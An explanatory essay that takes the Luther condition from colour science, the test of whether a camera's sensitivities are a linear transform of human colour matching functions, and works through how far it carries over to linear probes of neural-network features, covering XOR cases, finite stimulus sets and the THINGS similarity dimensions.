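# When a model's internal features are a linear transform of human concepts

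## When does a camera see colour as a person does?

The Luther condition is colour science's test for whether a camera can record colour exactly as a person sees it. A camera has three sensitivity curves, one for each of its red, green and blue channels, and the human eye has three, one for each type of colour receptor. The camera meets the condition if scaling its curves and adding them together can reproduce each of the eye's curves. Its curves may look quite different from the eye's on a graph and still meet the condition.

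A similar question comes up with neural networks. A network computes long lists of numbers as it turns an image or a sentence into an output, and researchers would like to know whether those numbers represent human concepts in other coordinates or make different distinctions. The camera rule suggests what a strict test might look like, but only by analogy, because the theorem behind it concerns light and linear sensors, and a neural network is not a linear sensor. To work out which parts of the theorem still apply to networks, we need to look at the colour case in some detail.

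### Lights and sensors as lists of numbers

A light's spectrum is the power it carries at each wavelength. Visible light runs from roughly 400 to 700 nanometres, so measuring the power every 10 nanometres describes a light as a vector of 31 numbers. *Designing Color Filters that Make Cameras More Colorimetric* (Finlayson and Zhu, 2020) treats this sampling as fine enough for accurate colour work. If the light comes off a painted wall, each number is the lamp's power at that wavelength times the fraction the paint reflects.

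A sensor is also described by 31 numbers, its sensitivity at each wavelength. Its reading is the dot product of the light's power and the sensitivity, which means the two are multiplied at each wavelength and the products are added up. Because this reduces 31 numbers to one, many different lights produce the same reading.

The eye's receptors also work this way. Daytime colour vision depends mainly on three types of cone, most sensitive to long, middle and short wavelengths. A cone's response depends only on how fast it absorbs photons, so a dim light near its peak sensitivity can have the same effect as a bright light far from the peak. *Colorimetry*, a handbook chapter on colour measurement by Brainard and Stockman, describes each cone as effectively colour blind and explains that people see colour by comparing the outputs of all three types. The sensitivity curves of the three types are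 called the cone fundamentals.

Colour scientists first measured these curves indirectly, through a matching experiment. An observer looks at a small field split in two, with a test light of a single wavelength in one half and a mixture of three fixed lights, the primaries, in the other. The observer adjusts the intensities of the primaries until the halves look the same. In the version by Stiles and Burch that Brainard and Stockman describe, the primaries had wavelengths of 645, 526 and 444 nanometres. Usually no mixture works, because the cones' sensitivities overlap and no real light stimulates just one type. The observer then moves one primary to the test side, and the experimenter records its amount as negative. Repeating this across the spectrum yields three curves, the colour matching functions, which give the amount of each primary needed to match each wavelength.

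Two facts make these curves useful. First, matches are additive. If light A matches light B, and C matches D, then A plus C matches B plus D. The curves can therefore predict the match for any spectrum, and these predictions agree well with experiments. Second, the curves are a linear transform of the cone fundamentals. When the two halves match, each cone type responds equally to both, so its sensitivity at the test wavelength equals a weighted sum of the three primary amounts. The weights are that cone's responses to the three primaries, which are the same for every test wavelength. Three cone types with three weights each make a 3 by 3 matrix that converts one set of curves into the other. The most widely used matching functions, which the International Commission on Illumination standardised in 1931 under the names X, Y and Z, are defined for imaginary primaries chosen so that no value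 is negative.

All of this concerns whether two lights match, not what a colour looks like, which also depends on the surroundings. The standard curves for "the eye" are averages over observers, who differ somewhat in their lens pigment and receptors.

### Metamers, null space and span

Metamers are physically different lights that an observer cannot tell apart. MacAdam (1967), in *Color Science and Color Photography*, gives the example of two green samples whose reflectance curves differ a good deal. The samples match under a tungsten lamp but have visibly different colours in daylight. Daylight changes the spectrum that reaches the eye from each sample, and the two new spectra do not excite the cones equally.

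The difference between two metamers is a vector with both positive and negative entries whose dot product with each cone's sensitivity curve is zero. All such vectors together form the eye's null space, the set of input differences to which it does not respond. With 31 samples and three independent cone curves, the null space has 31 − 3 = 28 dimensions, so by this count the eye does not respond to most of the ways two spectra can differ.

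The span of the cone fundamentals is the three-dimensional set of all curves you can make by scaling and adding those three. The span and the null space determine each other, because each contains exactly the vectors perpendicular to everything in the other (two vectors are perpendicular when their dot product is zero). A camera with three independent sensitivity curves likewise has a three-dimensional span and a 28-dimensional null space. It also has its own metamers, which are pairs of lights that produce the same three readings.

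### The Luther condition

A camera satisfies the Luther condition when its spectral sensitivities are a linear transform of the colour matching functions. If the columns of a matrix Q are the camera's three sensitivity curves and the columns of a matrix X are the colour matching functions, the condition is X = QM for some 3 by 3 matrix M. The cone fundamentals can be used in place of the colour matching functions, because the two sets are linear transforms of each other. Equivalently, the camera's curves must have the same span as the eye's.

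MacAdam, who worked on colour at Kodak, traces the idea to James Clerk Maxwell, who proposed taking three photographs with sensitivities proportional to those of the eye. Maxwell lacked the photographic materials to do this, but thirty years later Frederic Ives had better ones and showed that the method worked. The more general version requires only that the sensitivities be linear combinations of the standard curves. MacAdam explains that the right combination depends on the coloured lights that will display the picture, and that changing those lights changes only the coefficients. Later papers usually cite a 1915 article by Ives's son Herbert and a 1927 article by the chemist Robert Luther, who was the first director of TU Dresden's institute for scientific photography, according to the university's *Robert Luther*. Because of this history, some writers call the condition the Maxwell-Ives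 criterion.

People did not always follow the principle, even after it became famous. MacAdam complained in 1967 that the makers of colour film had half forgotten it. In *Exact Reproduction of Colored Images*, Horn (1980) set out the conditions for making a picture that a person cannot tell from the original in colour, and wrote of existing systems that "these rules are not generally known or adhered to". Horn had in mind cases in which nobody can go and look at the original, such as pictures sent back from another planet.

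### Horn's proof

The condition is sufficient because, if X = QM, multiplying the camera's three readings by M (strictly, by its transpose) gives the eye's three values for any light. It is harder to show that the condition is also necessary. The proof appeared in the 1984 journal version of Horn's paper, and Finlayson and Zhu give a short form of it. With the intermediate steps filled in, the proof is as follows.

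Suppose some procedure correctly converts the camera's readings into the eye's responses for every possible light. It doesn't have to be a matrix; it could be any function, even an enormous lookup table. If two lights give the same camera readings, the procedure returns the same answer for both. That answer is correct for both lights, so they must look alike to a person.

Let n be any vector in the camera's null space. It probably has negative entries, so it is not itself a light. But if we add a small enough multiple of n to a light with some power at every wavelength, every entry stays positive. Both the original light and the new one are then physically possible, and the camera gives the same readings for them. By the previous step, they look alike to a person, so the eye does not respond to their difference, which is a multiple of n. This means n is also in the eye's null space, and the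 camera's null space lies inside the eye's.

Each cone curve is perpendicular to everything in the eye's null space. The camera's null space is part of the eye's, so each cone curve is also perpendicular to everything in the camera's null space. The vectors perpendicular to the camera's null space are exactly those in the span of the camera's curves, so each cone curve is a weighted sum of the camera's curves.

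The argument so far shows only that the eye's span lies inside the camera's. Both spans have three dimensions, and a three-dimensional subspace of a three-dimensional space is the whole space, so the two spans are equal. The matrix M therefore exists and has an inverse, and the camera satisfies the Luther condition.

The proof allows any function as a correction, but if one works for all lights, a 3 by 3 matrix works too. The proof also relies on the camera and the eye having the same number of channels. Without that, the eye can confuse every pair of lights the camera confuses even though their spans differ. Brainard and Stockman mention people who lack one of the three cone types but have the other two in normal form, and who accept every match that a person with normal vision makes. If normal vision takes the place of the camera and such a person takes the place of the eye, the inclusion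 holds, but the spans have three and two dimensions, and people with normal vision see differences that the other person does not. Similarly, the span of a six-channel camera could contain the eye's span, so the camera would measure human colour perfectly while also separating lights that people match.

### Two toy cameras

An example with three wavelengths and two receptors can show all this. Let the eye's sensitivities be e1 = (1, 1, 0) and e2 = (0, 1, 1). The eye's null space is the line spanned by (1, −1, 1), because both sensitivities have a zero dot product with that vector.

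Camera A has sensitivities (1, 2, 1) and (2, 3, 1). It passes because the first is e1 + e2 and the second is 2e1 + e2, even though both respond at all three wavelengths and no receptor does. Subtracting its first reading from its second gives the response of e1, and subtracting its second reading from twice its first gives the response of e2.

Camera B has sensitivities (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). It doesn't see colour as a person does, because every combination of its sensors weights the first two wavelengths equally, so none gives e2, which is (0, 1, 1). It fails even though its sensors look much more like the eye's than the other camera's do. Its first sensor is identical to e1, and its second differs from e2 only by missing the middle wavelength. Three lights demonstrate the failure.

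| Light | Eye | Camera A | Camera B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | (3, 2) | (5, 8) | (3, 1) |
| (1, 2, 1) | (3, 3) | (6, 9) | (3, 1) |
| (2, 1, 2) | (3, 3) | (6, 9) | (3, 2) |

People can tell the first light from the second, but camera B gives (3, 1) for both. The second and third lights look the same to people, but camera B gives them different readings. Camera A distinguishes the first pair but not the second, as people do.

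Camera B's first error is more serious than its second because it can't be repaired. The camera records (3, 1) for two lights that people see as different, and no matrix, table or neural network applied to the readings afterwards can recover which light was there. Software can only guess, perhaps well if one of the lights is much more common than the other. Software could in principle correct the second error by learning to treat (3, 1) and (3, 2) as one colour, except that (3, 1) is also the reading for a light that people see as a different colour.

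The theorem assumes that all lights are possible, so a test on a narrower set can also hide the failure completely. Suppose that the second and third entries of every test light are equal, as in (1, 2, 2) or (3, 1, 1). For these lights, camera B's first reading equals the response of e1, and doubling its second reading gives the response of e2. A linear correction then scores perfectly, although camera B's sensitivities still do not span the eye's.

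### Real cameras

Ordinary cameras do not meet the condition exactly. A second paper by Finlayson and Zhu, *Unifying Optimization Methods for Color Filter Design* (2020), gives two practical reasons: the sensors have to be manufacturable and keep image noise low. Using measured sensitivities for 28 cameras, from professional models to phones, the first Finlayson and Zhu paper found an average of 0.918 on a score that reaches 1 only when the spans coincide.

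How much this matters depends on the surface being photographed. Finlayson and Zhu computed the readings a Canon 5D Mark II would give for 1,995 measured surface reflectances under standard daylight, fitted the best 3 by 3 correction, and compared the results with the true colours. They measured error in a unit where 1 is about the smallest difference a person notices. The median error was 1.03, so for roughly half the surfaces a person would barely notice the error, if at all. But the error exceeded 11 for the worst 1% of surfaces and reached 19 for the worst one. The mean error of 1.65 gives little indication of these large errors.

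The correction works as well as it does because real reflectances vary smoothly with wavelength, and six to eight basic curves can often describe them. Finlayson and Zhu note that if three curves were enough, a 3 by 3 matrix would correct the camera's colours exactly under any one lamp, whether or not the camera met the Luther condition. This is a milder form of the earlier toy case of the narrow test.

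In MacAdam's example of such a failure, one of the best colour films then available gave bluish sand verbena, blue anemones and bluish orchids a reddish cast. The film's red layer was most sensitive at 655 nanometres, but the Maxwell-Ives principle requires a peak between 599 and 607. Many plant pigments absorb much less light at the far red end of the spectrum, where the film responded strongly and the eye barely responds. An experimental film with sensitivities closer to those the principle requires reproduced the flowers' colours correctly.

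Changing the film altered what was recorded, and Finlayson and Zhu do much the same for digital cameras by putting a specially designed coloured filter in front of the lens. The filter changes the camera's sensitivities and so moves its span. With it, the Canon's mean error in daylight fell from 1.65 to 0.46, but the filter absorbs most of the light. Other work still corrects colours after capture. In *Illuminant-Adaptive 3D Lookup Tables for Camera Color Correction*, Rota, Cogo and colleagues (2026) note that real sensors generally violate the Luther condition. They replace the matrix with a non-linear table that adapts to the lamp, reducing colour errors by up to 20% compared with existing methods. Such a table can exploit the fact that some spectra are more likely than others, but under a given lamp it still returns the same colour for any two surfaces that give the same readings.

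### Features, concept scores and linear probes

In a neural network, the features correspond to the camera's readings. They are the vector of numbers that the network computes internally for an input at a given layer, which is one stage of the calculation from input to output. Concept scores correspond to the eye's responses. They are numbers that describe the same input in terms of human concepts, and they may come from people's judgements (such as how large or dangerous the animal in a photograph is), from labels, or from known generating factors, such as the angle at which a program drew a chair. A linear probe corresponds to the correction matrix. It is a linear map that researchers fit to predict the concept scores from the features on one group of inputs, and then test on inputs not used in the fitting.

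## What carries over when the sensor is a neural network?

The Luther condition compares sensitivity curves, so the analogy needs counterparts for the curves as well as the readings. A camera's curve corresponds to the whole calculation that produces one feature from an input. A cone's curve corresponds to whatever leads a person from the input to a judgement, or to the rule that assigns the label or generating factor.

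| Colour | Neural network |
|---|---|
| A light | An input, such as a photograph or a sentence |
| The camera's sensitivity curves | The calculations that produce the features |
| The cone fundamentals | The judgements or rules that produce the concept scores |
| The 3 by 3 correction matrix | A linear probe |
| Two lights with the same camera readings | Two inputs with the same features |

The usual way to compare two systems of this kind is to present the same stimuli to both and measure how far their internal representations agree (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023, *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*). No published work appears to have applied the Luther condition in this setting. Some steps of Horn's proof use only linear algebra, but others depend on facts about light, so each needs checking separately.

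One minor difference is that a probe needs a constant as well as a matrix. In darkness the camera's readings and the eye's responses are all zero, so a matrix alone can convert one into the other, but a network has no natural zero of this kind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting networks, writes a probe's prediction as g(Wh + b), where h is the vector of features, W and b are the fitted weights and constants, and g is a final function that is unnecessary for predicting numerical scores.

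### Confusing single inputs and confusing averages

Horn proved that if a camera never confuses two lights that people can tell apart, a matrix can convert the camera's readings into the eye's responses. When two lights shine together, the camera's readings add, and so do the eye's responses. Any function that correctly converts readings into responses must therefore turn sums into sums, and for the same reason it must turn a doubled reading into a doubled response. A function that does this for every light is linear, so it can be written as a matrix.

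Averaging two photographs pixel by pixel produces a double exposure, and its features are generally not the average of the two original sets of features. A person's judgement of the double exposure would not be the average of their judgements of the originals either. So if a network never gives the same features to two inputs that differ on a concept, it follows only that the concept is some function of the features, and that function may be very far from linear.

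A network with two features, each either off (0) or on (1), is enough to show this. The concept is "exactly one feature is on", and the four possible inputs are equally common.

| First feature | Second feature | Exactly one is on | Best linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The network gives every input different features, so a table with four rows recovers the concept perfectly, but a linear formula cannot. *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (2019) shows that the first row forces the constant to be 0 and the middle rows force both weights to be 1, so the formula gives 2 for the last row instead of 0. The concept is true half the time whether the first feature is on or off, and the same holds for the second feature. Since the two features are uncorrelated, combining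 them does not help, and the best linear fit predicts 0.5 for every input and explains none of the variance.

Logicians call this concept "exclusive or", and *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) credits Minsky and Papert with observing that no linear classifier can compute it. If the network also computes the product of the two original features, the concept equals their sum minus twice their product, which is linear in these three features. Whether a concept passes a linear test thus depends on which features the network has computed by the layer being tested.

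In a sense, the network does confuse two pairs of inputs here. One pair consists of the input with both features off and the input with both on, and the other consists of the two remaining inputs. Both pairs have average features of (0.5, 0.5), but the concept averages 0 in one pair and 1 in the other. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this condition. A linear map from one set of representations to another exists if and only if, whenever a weighted sum of the first set is zero, the sum of the second set with the same weights is also zero. A linear probe with a constant can therefore reproduce the concept scores only if collections of inputs with the same average features always have the same average concept scores.

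This is the counterpart of the null-space step in Horn's proof, but photographs do not mix the way lights do. Because a mixture of two lights is itself a light, a camera that confuses no lights cannot confuse averages of lights either. But a test on single inputs can miss every confusion between averages when the inputs are photographs, because mixing two photographs does not produce a photograph with their average features.

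Gideoni and colleagues used the theorem to compare vision models with language models. An analogy such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" is a weighted sum that cancels, at least approximately. They collected images for 746 concepts that appear in 15,455 such analogies, and checked whether the fourth concept was among the ten nearest to the point the analogy predicted. It was more than 75% of the time for text models, but less than 45% of the time for vision models. They conclude that no linear map connects the two. That is a little stronger than the theorem allows, because sums that cancel in text but not in vision rule out a linear map from text features to vision features, but not one from vision features to text features.

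### Why the map should be linear

If we accepted any function from features to concepts, not just a linear one, a language model would pass the test for every concept that depends only on the text of the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a decoder-only transformer, the standard design for language models, almost surely gives different features to any two different prompts, where the features are those of the prompt's last word or word fragment. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, which found no two prompts with the same features. Since each prompt has its own features, some function maps those features to any concept that the text determines. The proof covers networks with random weights before any training, so passing this test is no evidence that a network has learned the concept.

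Another reason to use a linear map is that the next layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the features, as Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*. A single unit in that layer can therefore directly compute a concept that is a weighted sum of the features, while a concept that takes a complicated function to recover would require further layers. A linear test thus measures what a layer makes available in one step, which is narrower than all the information it contains.

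A linear probe can be much more accurate for one concept than for a closely related one. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nanda and others fitted linear probes to a network trained on records of games of Othello, a board game. Probes for whether a stone was black or white were right only 62% to 75% of the time, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move reached 99% accuracy at the fourth layer.

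These two descriptions of a stone are related by an exclusive or. A stone is white when exactly one of two statements is true: that it belongs to the player about to move, and that Black is about to move. A network that represents whether each statement is true has enough information to compute the colour, even though a linear probe for colour does badly. If Nanda and the others had probed only for black and white, they might have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

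### More features than concepts

The argument also fails at the step where the two spans must be equal because both have three dimensions. A network layer often has hundreds or thousands of features, while a researcher may have scores for only a dozen concepts, so the span of the features can contain all of the concepts and much more.

The six-channel camera mentioned earlier was in the same position, and one extra channel is enough to put a camera there. Suppose three of a camera's sensitivity curves are the colour matching functions and a fourth responds only at the far red end of the spectrum. The camera's null space has 27 dimensions and lies inside the eye's 28-dimensional null space. The first three readings give human colour without error, but the fourth differs for some pairs of reds that look identical to a person.

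Some cameras take more than three readings per pixel. Finlayson and Zhu describe earlier work in which a camera photographs each scene twice, once through a coloured filter, and a 6 by 3 matrix converts the six readings at each pixel into human colour values. Metamers can also be defined for any number of channels, as *What Color is the Sky (for a non-human) ?* (2026) does by modelling any animal's eye as a set of linear sensors.

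The four-channel camera sees colour as a person does in the sense that its readings determine human colour, but it also makes distinctions that people don't. For three-channel cameras, we can check both properties with a single condition. Networks need separate tests for whether the concepts lie in the span of the features and whether the features carry anything else.

### A finite set of inputs

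Horn's proof also relies on having every possible light available, but a researcher comparing a network with people has only a fixed set of stimuli, perhaps a few hundred photographs.

The linear algebra still works if the inputs take the place of the wavelengths. A feature's values on all the inputs in the set form a list that Wang and colleagues call an activation vector. Each concept's scores on the same inputs also form a list. A concept lies in the span of the features if its list of scores is a weighted sum of their activation vectors, plus an optional constant.

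Wang and colleagues used spans of this kind to compare pairs of networks with the same design, trained from different random starting points. They counted two groups of units as an exact match if their activation vectors had the same span. They also counted approximate matches, in which the distance from each unit's vector to the other group's span was at most a set fraction of the vector's length. They found very little match in almost all the convolutional layers, the main processing stages of these image networks. If two networks of the same design differ this much, an exact match between a network and a person would be surprising.

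Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, argues that this is the wrong standard. Two layers with no match may still have spans of the same dimension, which makes the spans isomorphic, meaning some invertible linear map turns one into the other. But equal dimension is too lenient a test for the present purpose. Camera B in the earlier toy example had a two-dimensional span, like the eye's, but gave the same readings for lights that people see as different. Johnson also points out that two networks can produce identical outputs without matching at a hidden layer, which is a good reason to say which layer a result concerns.

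Using a finite set of stimuli also creates a problem that colour scientists rarely face. Suppose a layer has 768 features and the stimulus set has 500 photographs. If the 500 activation vectors are linearly independent, as they easily can be, a weighted sum of the features can exactly reproduce any list of 500 numbers, whether they are ratings of how dangerous each animal looks or the last digits of 500 phone numbers. The theorem of Gideoni and colleagues gives the same result. No weighted sum of linearly independent vectors cancels unless every weight is zero, so any set of concept scores satisfies the theorem's condition.

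In such a case, a perfect fit on the inputs used for fitting is therefore uninformative. Only a test on new inputs is informative, and the probe for phone numbers will fail it. In the Canon experiment, by contrast, Finlayson and Zhu fitted a matrix of nine numbers to three colour values for each of 1,995 surfaces. Nine numbers are too few to fit 5,985 arbitrary values, so a good fit was informative in itself.

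Held-out inputs help only if they vary in the right ways. Suppose a researcher fits a probe for feature a using only inputs for which feature b is off. On these inputs, "a is on" and "exactly one of a and b is on" are equivalent, so the probe might be detecting either. Distinguishing them requires inputs with b on, where one condition is true exactly when the other is false.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) attributes this worry to Marks, who observed that linear probes can often read exclusive-or concepts from real models. The paper also gives a reason why probes may generalise better than this suggests. In its small example network, reading the exclusive or took weights as large as 13.3, while reading *a* took weights of at most 4. Researchers usually penalise large weights when fitting a probe, which would favour a probe that reads *a*.

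### The data-driven Luther condition

Colour science has a precedent for testing only some inputs. Finlayson and Zhu define a data-driven Luther condition, which demands the linear relation only for spectra that are likely to occur. If the columns of a matrix C are those spectra, the condition is

CᵀX = CᵀQM

where Q and X hold the curves of the camera and the eye, as before. CᵀQ is a table of camera readings with one row for each light, and CᵀX is the matching table of human colour values. Replace the first table with features and the second with concept scores, and the equation describes a linear probe, apart from the constant.

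The ordinary condition, X = QM, is the special case in which C contains each wavelength on its own and is therefore the identity matrix. Finlayson and Zhu designed filters to meet each version of the condition as closely as possible. The filter designed for likely spectra left colour errors about a quarter smaller than the filter designed for all spectra.

A linear fit that works under one set of conditions may not work under another. When Finlayson and Zhu extended their test to 102 lamps, they fitted a separate correction matrix for each. Likewise, a probe that works on photographs of animals may need new weights for drawings of animals, or may fail on drawings no matter what weights it uses.

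A camera is linear, so you can predict its response to every light by measuring its response at 31 wavelengths, and anyone who doubts a result on likely spectra can check the full condition. No similar set of measurements exists for a network. Its behaviour on one group of inputs does not determine its behaviour on another, so each result is established only for the kind of inputs used to obtain it.

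### A weak and a strong criterion

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the concept and the dataset. Once these are fixed, let f(x) be the vector of features that the network computes for an input x, and let y(x) be the vector of concept scores. The inputs come from a stated distribution, such as photographs of animals.

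The **weak form** of the criterion is that concepts are linear in features. There must be a matrix W and a constant vector b such that

y(x) = W f(x) + b

for inputs from the distribution in general, including inputs that played no part in finding W and b.

The **strong form** adds that features are linear in concepts, up to a small residual. There must also be a matrix A and a constant vector m such that

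f(x) = A y(x) + m + e(x)

where the residual e(x) is uncorrelated with the concept scores and has a small variance compared with A y(x).

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) define almost exactly this second relation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They call a network that satisfies it a "linear world model" of the chosen factors. They measure the residual by dividing its variance by the variance that the factors account for, so a ratio of 0.25 means that the factors account for 80% of the variance in the features.

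They wanted a stricter standard because the weak form can be too easy to meet. A linear probe can read almost any smooth quantity from a large enough collection of random non-linear features, even on new inputs, so a network may pass without having learned anything about the concept. Their measurements of the fit in both directions bear on how often this happens in trained networks.

The strong form needs both equations. Suppose a network has a single feature, equal to the sum of two concept scores. The feature is linear in the concepts, with no residual, but you cannot recover either score from the sum. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes a similar distinction between what a network represents linearly and what is linearly accessible, and notes that researchers have often treated the two as equivalent. Lee and colleagues use "strong" and "weak" differently, to distinguish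 whether all of the concepts a network uses are linear directions or only some of them.

With three features and three independent concept scores, the strong form holds with no residual whenever the weak form holds with no error. This is the case for a camera, where the criterion becomes the data-driven Luther condition when applied over a set of likely lights. With more features than scores, rescaling the features can change the size of the strong form's residual, whereas rescaling a camera's channels never changes whether it meets the Luther condition.

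If all four readings of the four-channel camera have the same variance and the fourth is uncorrelated with the others, human colour accounts for 75% of the variance in the readings. Amplifying the fourth channel tenfold reduces that share to about 3%, although the camera measures colour exactly as well as before.

The result also depends on how the researcher expresses the concept in numbers. Kutluozen and colleagues warn that a factor scores low on their tests if the network encodes it faithfully but along a curve. Lee and colleagues list studies that found the days of the week arranged in a circle in the features of some language models. Scoring the days from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday puts Monday and Sunday farthest apart, and no linear map can turn those numbers into a circle. A linear map can produce the circle if each day's score is instead a pair of coordinates on a circle.

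A large residual is also hard to interpret because it contains everything the network responds to that the concept scores leave out, some of which may also be human concepts. If a researcher scores animals for size and danger, features that respond to fur or the background count towards the residual, although people notice those too. Adding more concept scores can only shrink the residual. Colour scientists never had to decide how many scores to use, because the eye has three types of cone.

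## What would take the place of the cone fundamentals?

Both forms of the criterion compare features with concept scores, but neither specifies which concepts to score. Anyone testing a camera can avoid this problem by using the X, Y and Z curves of 1931, known as the standard observer.

### How colour science got its standard observer

The curves came from matching experiments in the 1920s, in which David Wright tested just ten observers and John Guild seven. They used different primaries, but a 3 by 3 matrix converts matches made with one set of primaries into matches made with another, so the International Commission on Illumination could combine their results. It then chose another matrix to produce the X, Y and Z curves, mostly for convenience. These curves have no negative values, which made calculations by hand or slide rule easier, and one of them equals the eye's overall sensitivity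 to brightness. These choices changed the axes but not the span, so they did not affect which lights match.

Seventeen people could represent everyone because most people have the same three types of cone, and because judging whether two halves of a field look the same requires little interpretation.

Observers still differ, because the lens yellows with age and absorbs more short-wavelength light, the yellow pigment over the centre of the retina varies in density, and the cone pigments vary slightly from person to person. Even one person's matches depend on the size of the field. The 1931 curves apply to a field 2 degrees across, about the width of a thumb at arm's length, and the commission later added a second standard observer for a 10-degree field. The standard observer may therefore match no individual exactly, but the variation is in the shape of the curves, and nobody disputes that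 there are three of them.

Researchers can infer dimensions from people's similarity judgements, ask people for labels and ratings, or use the settings of a program that generates images. These substitutes are needed because no organ contains concept receptors that researchers could count.

### The THINGS odd-one-out experiment

THINGS is a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, chosen to represent the things that American English has names for. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 12,340 people made 4.7 million judgements about these objects. In each trial, a person saw three photographs and clicked on the odd one out. The instructions told people to focus on the object but did not explain what should make one odd. The participants, online workers, earned 10 cents for 20 trials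 and typically took about three seconds over each. The researchers had collected 5.5 million answers but discarded about 15%, mainly from people who answered too fast or too repetitively.

The third photograph sets the context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019), which analysed the first 1.45 million judgements, gives the example of a tomato. People might pair it with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine. Given a lipstick and a rock, they might pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because you can throw both. Over many trials, people compare each object with others in many respects, which researchers don't have to name in advance.

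Showing every possible triplet once would take 1.06 billion trials, so Zheng and colleagues used a model to fill the gaps. Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding, or SPoSE, gives each object a list of scores, none of them negative. The similarity *s* of two objects is the dot product of their lists. The probability that people treat objects i and j as the most similar pair, leaving k as the odd one out, is

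P(i, j) = exp(s_ij) / [exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk)]

For example, if the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%.

Fitting starts from random scores on 90 dimensions. A computer adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible, subject to a penalty proportional to the sum of all the scores. The penalty shrinks any score that doesn't help predict choices, and on some dimensions every score falls almost to zero. Zheng and colleagues discarded those dimensions and kept 49. A typical object had non-zero scores on 14 of them. Hebart and colleagues fitted the same model to the full data and obtained 66 dimensions.

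The objects that score highest on a dimension usually have something obvious in common. Some dimensions correspond to categories such as animals, food, clothes and furniture, others to materials such as metal and wood, and one to red things. Fitting the larger dataset separated some qualities that the earlier fit had mixed, such as "plant-related" and "green", and produced a dimension for desserts rather than food in general. One of the researchers named all 66 dimensions afterwards by looking at them, although participants had mostly agreed with the same researcher's labels for the original 49.

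The scores also predict judgements that were not used to fit the model. Zheng and colleagues chose 48 objects and refitted the model without any triplet that contained two of them. The predicted similarities between those objects correlated with the measured ones at 0.90.

### How many dimensions are there?

*VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) criticizes some of SPoSE's statistical methods. SPoSE's penalty implies that scores should become steadily rarer as they get larger, but the fitted scores cluster at zero, with a broad spread of larger values. The paper's method, Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings (VICE), builds this pattern into its starting assumptions. It also estimates the uncertainty of each score and keeps a dimension only if more than five objects have scores that are confidently above zero.

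Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) took another approach, abbreviated SRF, in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*. They first estimated how similar each pair of objects was from how often people kept the two together when both appeared. They then looked for non-negative scores whose dot products reproduced those similarities.

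| Method | Source | Judgements | Dimensions | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPoSE | Zheng and colleagues | 1.45 million | 49 | 63.7% |
| SPoSE | Muttenthaler and colleagues | about 1.5 million | 52 on average | 63.7% |
| VICE | Muttenthaler and colleagues | about 1.5 million | 44 on average | 63.8% |
| SPoSE | Hebart and colleagues | 4.7 million | 66 | 64.1% |
| SRF | Mahner and colleagues | 4.7 million | 35 | 64.0% |

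Guessing would be right a third of the time. All five fits predict choices about equally well, although the largest has nearly twice as many dimensions as the smallest. We therefore can't determine how many dimensions people use from predictive accuracy alone.

SPoSE's penalty affects the number of dimensions because merging similar ones lowers the penalty. Suppose two dimensions each give a score of 1 to every plant. Together they add 2 to the similarity of any two plants, at a penalty of 2 per plant. A single dimension with a score of 1.41 also adds 2, but the penalty is only 1.41. Such a merger could produce a mixture like "plant-related and green". If the concept scores contain only the mixture, a network can pass the linear test without separating the two qualities.

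### Why similarities do not determine the axes

Suppose each object has two scores, one for being an animal and one for being round. Rotating all the objects together changes both scores but leaves every dot product unchanged.

| Object | Animal | Round | First score after rotation | Second score after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5 | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| Ball | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ladybird | 5 | 5 | 7 | −1 |

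The rotation leaves the similarity between the dog and the ball at 0, and the ladybird's similarity to each of them at 25. The choice model uses only similarities, so it makes the same predictions from either set of scores. Similarity judgements can determine how the objects are arranged relative to one another, but not which directions to call "animal" and "round".

Requiring scores to be non-negative rules out this rotation. The dog and the ball are perpendicular, and two perpendicular vectors can avoid negative scores only if each lies along an axis. The original scores are therefore the only solution, apart from swapping the two columns. With real data, few pairs are exactly perpendicular, so a small rotation may leave every score non-negative. The penalty on the sum of the scores then helps to choose between solutions. A vector of length 5 has a sum of 5 if it lies along an axis, but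 7 if its scores are 3 and 4, so the penalty favours axes on which most objects score close to zero.

These rules work imperfectly. When Zheng and colleagues repeated their fit from other random starting points, they got between 47 and 50 dimensions, and only about 39 matched closely between any two runs. VICE was somewhat more stable, with an average of 87% of its dimensions closely matched in the other runs, compared with 81% for SPoSE in the same comparison.

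A rotation doesn't affect whether the features meet the linear criterion. It is an invertible linear transform, like the matrix that produced X, Y and Z, so if the features predict the original scores linearly, they also predict the rotated ones linearly. The choice of axes matters only if we want to know about a particular concept, such as "animal". Going from 66 dimensions to 35, however, can affect whether the features meet the criterion, because it can change the span.

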